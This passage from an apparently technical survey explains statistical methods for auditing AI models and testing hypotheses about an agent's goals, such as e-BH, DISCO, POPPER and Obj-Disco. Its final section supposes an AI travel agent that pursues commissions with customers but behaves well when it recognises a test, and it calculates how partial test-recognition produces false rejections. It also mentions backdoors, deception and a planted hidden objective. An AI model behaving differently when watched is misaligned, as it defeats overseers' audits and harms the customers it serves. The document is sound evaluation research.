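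The second bound is computed from the finished run. Here ε is the average of E_A over the K_obs patterns, counting those that reached e_max as 0. Running e-BH at α* = α/ε then keeps the FDR at or below α, provided no true null hypothesis reached e_max. Madras and colleagues estimate that this condition fails with probability at most about 4 percent on average in the text tasks and 2 percent in the image tasks. Adding these figures to α = 0.1 gives overall FDR bounds of about 0.14 and 0.12.

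When an investigator tests goals, α* can rise considerably. If eight of ten hypotheses reach e_max and E_A is about 1, then ε is 0.2 and α* is 0.5, so e-BH can reject the other two hypotheses with e-values of only 2. To protect a single true goal, the investigator would again need a floor of 1/α.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

Nobody has a complete list of an image model's real habits, so Madras and colleagues estimated the FDR by retesting each discovery with 100 new queries. They counted a discovery as true if its retest p-value was at most 0.05. For the FDR, they mainly used Storey's estimator, which doubles the share of discoveries with retest p-values above 0.5, because a true null hypothesis produces such a p-value half the time. If three of ten discoveries have retest p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 0.6.

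Storey's estimator can be too high when the claims are badly wrong, because nearly all their p-values are then above 0.5. It gave 1.00 for self-reports on the hedging task, although about one discovery in nine passed the retest. The retests used the same investigator and target models as the search, so they test whether a pattern recurs when prompts are written the same way. A grading error in the search could also recur in the retests.

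The table gives averages per run at α = 0.1, with Storey's estimate of the FDR. "Adaptive e-BH" is a version of the search that uses the exact evidence but keeps the thresholds for K̄ hypotheses.

| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
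| Adaptive e-BH | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Reject at an e-value of 10 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO made over 60 percent more true discoveries than adaptive e-BH. One discovery was that prompts describing a gentle cat produce more orange cats than prompts describing an aggressive one. DISCO did poorly on the mirroring task, where it made about one true discovery per run, slightly fewer than the investigator agent with e-BH.

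The last row shows the uncorrected rule from the first section. Its low FDR here does not guarantee a low FDR in other searches. In a simulated search where real patterns were rare, it exceeded the FDR limit, while DISCO and adaptive e-BH stayed within it.

### Auditing a model with two opposed hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask whether a model has a failure mode, meaning a sufficiently common type of input on which its average score is below a threshold c. An auditor picks inputs in response to earlier results and stops when she likes. She tests two null hypotheses:

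- the model's null: the model scores at least c on every sufficiently common type of input;
- the auditor's null: by the time she has used a budget of m observations, her strategy will have settled on inputs where the model scores below c.

If the model has no failure mode, no strategy can settle on one, so at most one of these two hypotheses is true. By the partitioning argument, the auditor can test both at the full level α without a correction.

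The e-process against the model's null is a bet that the success rate is below c. With c = 0.83 and a rival rate of 0.63, each wrong answer multiplies the e-process by 0.37/0.17 = 2.18 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83 = 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would take it past 20, the rejection threshold at α = 0.05. The e-process against the auditor's null is a bet that the success rate is above c, but it starts betting only at observation m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can have power above α before observation m, because a strategy that has found nothing so far may still succeed within its budget.

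The approach was tested on science questions, with simulated errors in chemistry. The most powerful version re-estimated the failure rate as it went and spread its stake over many possible starting points, which helps when the auditor needs time to find the weak area. An auditor who already knew the weak area could need as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with strategies fixed in advance often missed the weak area and passed the model. Their conclusion was formally correct, because each auditor's null hypothesis concerns only her own strategy, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the model is reliable.

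In a second experiment, the auditor examined a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators in 88 percent of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement, even though it was not given the categories.

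### Testing whether behavior has changed

An e-value for a goal assumes that the model stays the same from scene to scene. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a way to check this through queries alone. The test sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, scores both outputs for some behavior such as toxicity, and multiplies a running e-value by

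[1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)] / exp(ε).

Here φ is a small neural network trained only on earlier prompts to detect a difference between the two sets of scores. Its output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so the factor is always positive. The tolerance ε is the largest difference in average φ that the auditor will accept. If the true difference is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1.

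Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. At α = 0.05 with no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80 percent of runs of 2,000 prompts. When it compared a model with itself, fewer than 5 percent of runs gave a false alarm. For translations by two different models, about 100 samples were enough to detect a difference in nearly every run.

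A change in a model's scores doesn't show that it has gained or lost any particular goal. In one experiment, further training on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes made Llama 3 more toxic than a version that others had trained to refuse less. An investigator who detects a shift like this should start new e-processes for the updated model, as described in the section on stopped e-BH.

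### Combining many small tests of one hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests a broad hypothesis through its specific implications. The hypotheses in the paper are about biology, economics and other fields, not AI models, but the method could suit candidate goals.

In POPPER, one language-model agent proposes a consequence of the null hypothesis, a second model checks that it follows, and another agent tests it statistically on existing data. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value of 1/(2√p), multiplies the e-values together, and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α. In one example, the null hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, a signaling protein. The first test gave p = 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088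 and raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047. The final product was 30.8, which is consistent with counting the missing result as p = 1.

POPPER requires each tested statement to follow from the main null hypothesis, in addition to the usual conditions for multiplying e-values and stopping early. To measure false rejections, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of real data sets so that the null hypothesis was true. At α = 0.1, POPPER's error rates on three collections of hypotheses were 0.10, 0.08 and 0.09, and it detected 58 to 64 percent of the real effects. A version that combined p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes the p-values are independent, had error rates of 0.17 to 0.31.

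Error control depended heavily on the agents. On one collection, the error rate rose to 0.34 without the relevance check and to 0.78 with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The checking model accepted 85 percent of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied, while human raters accepted 77 percent. Misread p-values caused 36 percent of the failures analyzed, and tests that did not follow from the hypothesis caused 17 percent.

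### From behavior patterns to goals

None of these studies applies e-BH or an online procedure to a list of candidate goals. Madras and colleagues come closest, and they note that nobody had previously shown e-BH controlling the FDR of discoveries driven by language models.

Their error rates don't carry over to goals, because the proportion of true null hypotheses is different. A careless search for patterns tests many true null hypotheses, so its FDR can approach 1. With mutually exclusive goals, even rejecting the whole list can give a low FDR, as in the earlier example of 40 goals.

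POPPER's approach carries over better. The investigator can treat "the agent has goal g" as the main null hypothesis and test statements about behavior that follow from it, which don't need exact probabilities. For example, she could define the lowest-fare goal as choosing the cheaper flight at least 85 percent of the time in every scene of a certain kind. Like the model's null in an adaptive audit, this hypothesis covers a range of rates, and she can bet against its boundary of 85 percent. With q = 0.5, choosing the cheaper flight multiplies the e-value by 0.5/0.85 = 0.59, and choosing the more expensive one multiplies it by 0.5/0.15 = 3.33. The expected factor is 1 at a rate of 85 percent and lower at any higher rate.

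This definition makes small errors in the rule for acting much less dangerous. The agent in the section on fixed lists, which chose the cheap flight 89.8 percent of the time instead of 90, is well inside the permitted range. However, the test has less power. If an agent chooses the cheap flight 80 percent of the time and q is ideal, ruling out "at least 85 percent" takes about 255 scenes, compared with 52 for ruling out exactly 90 percent.

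She still has to be sure the statement follows from the goal. An agent that wants the highest commission may recommend a cheaper flight if it expects the user to abandon an expensive booking. If she assumed it would always recommend the flight with the higher commission, she could rule out its real goal, however carefully she handled the statistics.

### Where candidate goals could come from

Candidate goals can come from training records. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method unrelated to DISCO that requires a series of training checkpoints and the developer's reward signal. A language model examines how responses changed in the cases where the objectives found so far explain the reward worst, then proposes new objectives in plain words. Obj-Disco keeps the one that most improves the explanation, provided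 that other language models can score it consistently and its scores follow a regular trend during training.

In a case study, the developer's reward was meant to make a model helpful. One run of Obj-Disco found three objectives: clear and specific advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Obj-Disco found at least one misaligned objective in 59 percent of 34 runs, so an investigator who relied on a single run would often find none. Asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample found no misaligned objectives.

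The weights also show why she shouldn't test each objective only by itself. A model trained on this mixture doesn't behave as if permissiveness were its only goal, so she could correctly reject that goal even though permissiveness was one of the things the training rewarded. To test the mixture, she has to include the whole weighted sum as a candidate.

Obj-Disco's objectives score responses between 0 and 1 but don't say how likely each response is. The usual training setup suggests how to fill this gap. Developers often reward a model's score r(a) minus a penalty, λ·log(p(a)/p₀(a)), for moving away from the original model's probabilities p₀. The probabilities that maximize the expected reward are

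p(a) = p₀(a)·exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ_b p₀(b)·exp(r(b)/λ).

This is the Boltzmann rule with each option weighted by the original model's probability of choosing it. Suppose the original model recommends the sponsored flight 30 percent of the time, that flight scores 0.8 on the objective and the alternative scores 0.3, and λ = 0.25. The odds of recommending the sponsored flight are then (0.3/0.7)·exp(2) = 3.2, a probability of 0.76.

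Training rarely reaches this optimum exactly, so 0.76 is only an estimate. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on the discovered objectives earned more than 90 percent of the original reward. This doesn't show that the choice probabilities are right, as an e-value requires, because two models can earn similar rewards while making different choices.

Chen and colleagues describe an auditing game in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden objective into a model and asked separate teams to find it, using prompts and tools for examining the model's internals. Naming the objective doesn't require action probabilities, but an investigator could use such a model to directly check her rule for how a goal leads to actions. If she wrongly rules out the planted objective in more than 10 percent of tests at α = 0.1, the rule or her scoring is wrong.

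### When the agent behaves differently under test

Suppose an AI travel agent pursues commissions with real customers but looks for low fares when it recognizes a test. In each scene, an agent seeking the highest commission would choose the sponsored flight with probability 0.9, while q gives each flight a probability of 0.5. If the agent chooses the cheaper flight twice in a row, the e-value against the commission goal reaches 25, and the investigator rejects that goal. The rejection is correct for the agent's behavior in the test but wrong for its behavior with customers.

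The agent can cause a false rejection by recognizing only some of the scenes as tests. If it picks the cheap flight 90 percent of the time when it recognizes a test and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the e-value against its real goal tends to grow once it recognizes about 21 percent of the scenes. Running more scenes then makes the false rejection look better supported.

An agent can pursue one goal under test prompts and another with real customers without violating any of the statistical assumptions. If it recognizes tests from the current prompt, it still responds independently of earlier scenes, so it satisfies the response condition. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may not hold beyond the prompts used in the search. The investigator should treat the agent's goal under test prompts and its goal with real customers as separate claims, as with laboratories that use different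 prompts.

She can use the test for behavioral change to compare the same model's choices on requests that look real and on versions with signs of a test, such as invented airlines. A rejection would show that the agent reacts to something in the wording, but not necessarily that it has recognized a test. If possible, she should also compute e-values from logs of real bookings, where the agent has less reason to behave as if someone were testing it.

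These checks can miss rare triggers. If one request in 1,000 triggers the agent's pursuit of commissions, a random sample of 200 requests has an 82 percent chance of containing no trigger. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find backdoors, which change behavior only on particular inputs. They also say that deception and deliberate underperformance are hard to score from prompts and responses alone.
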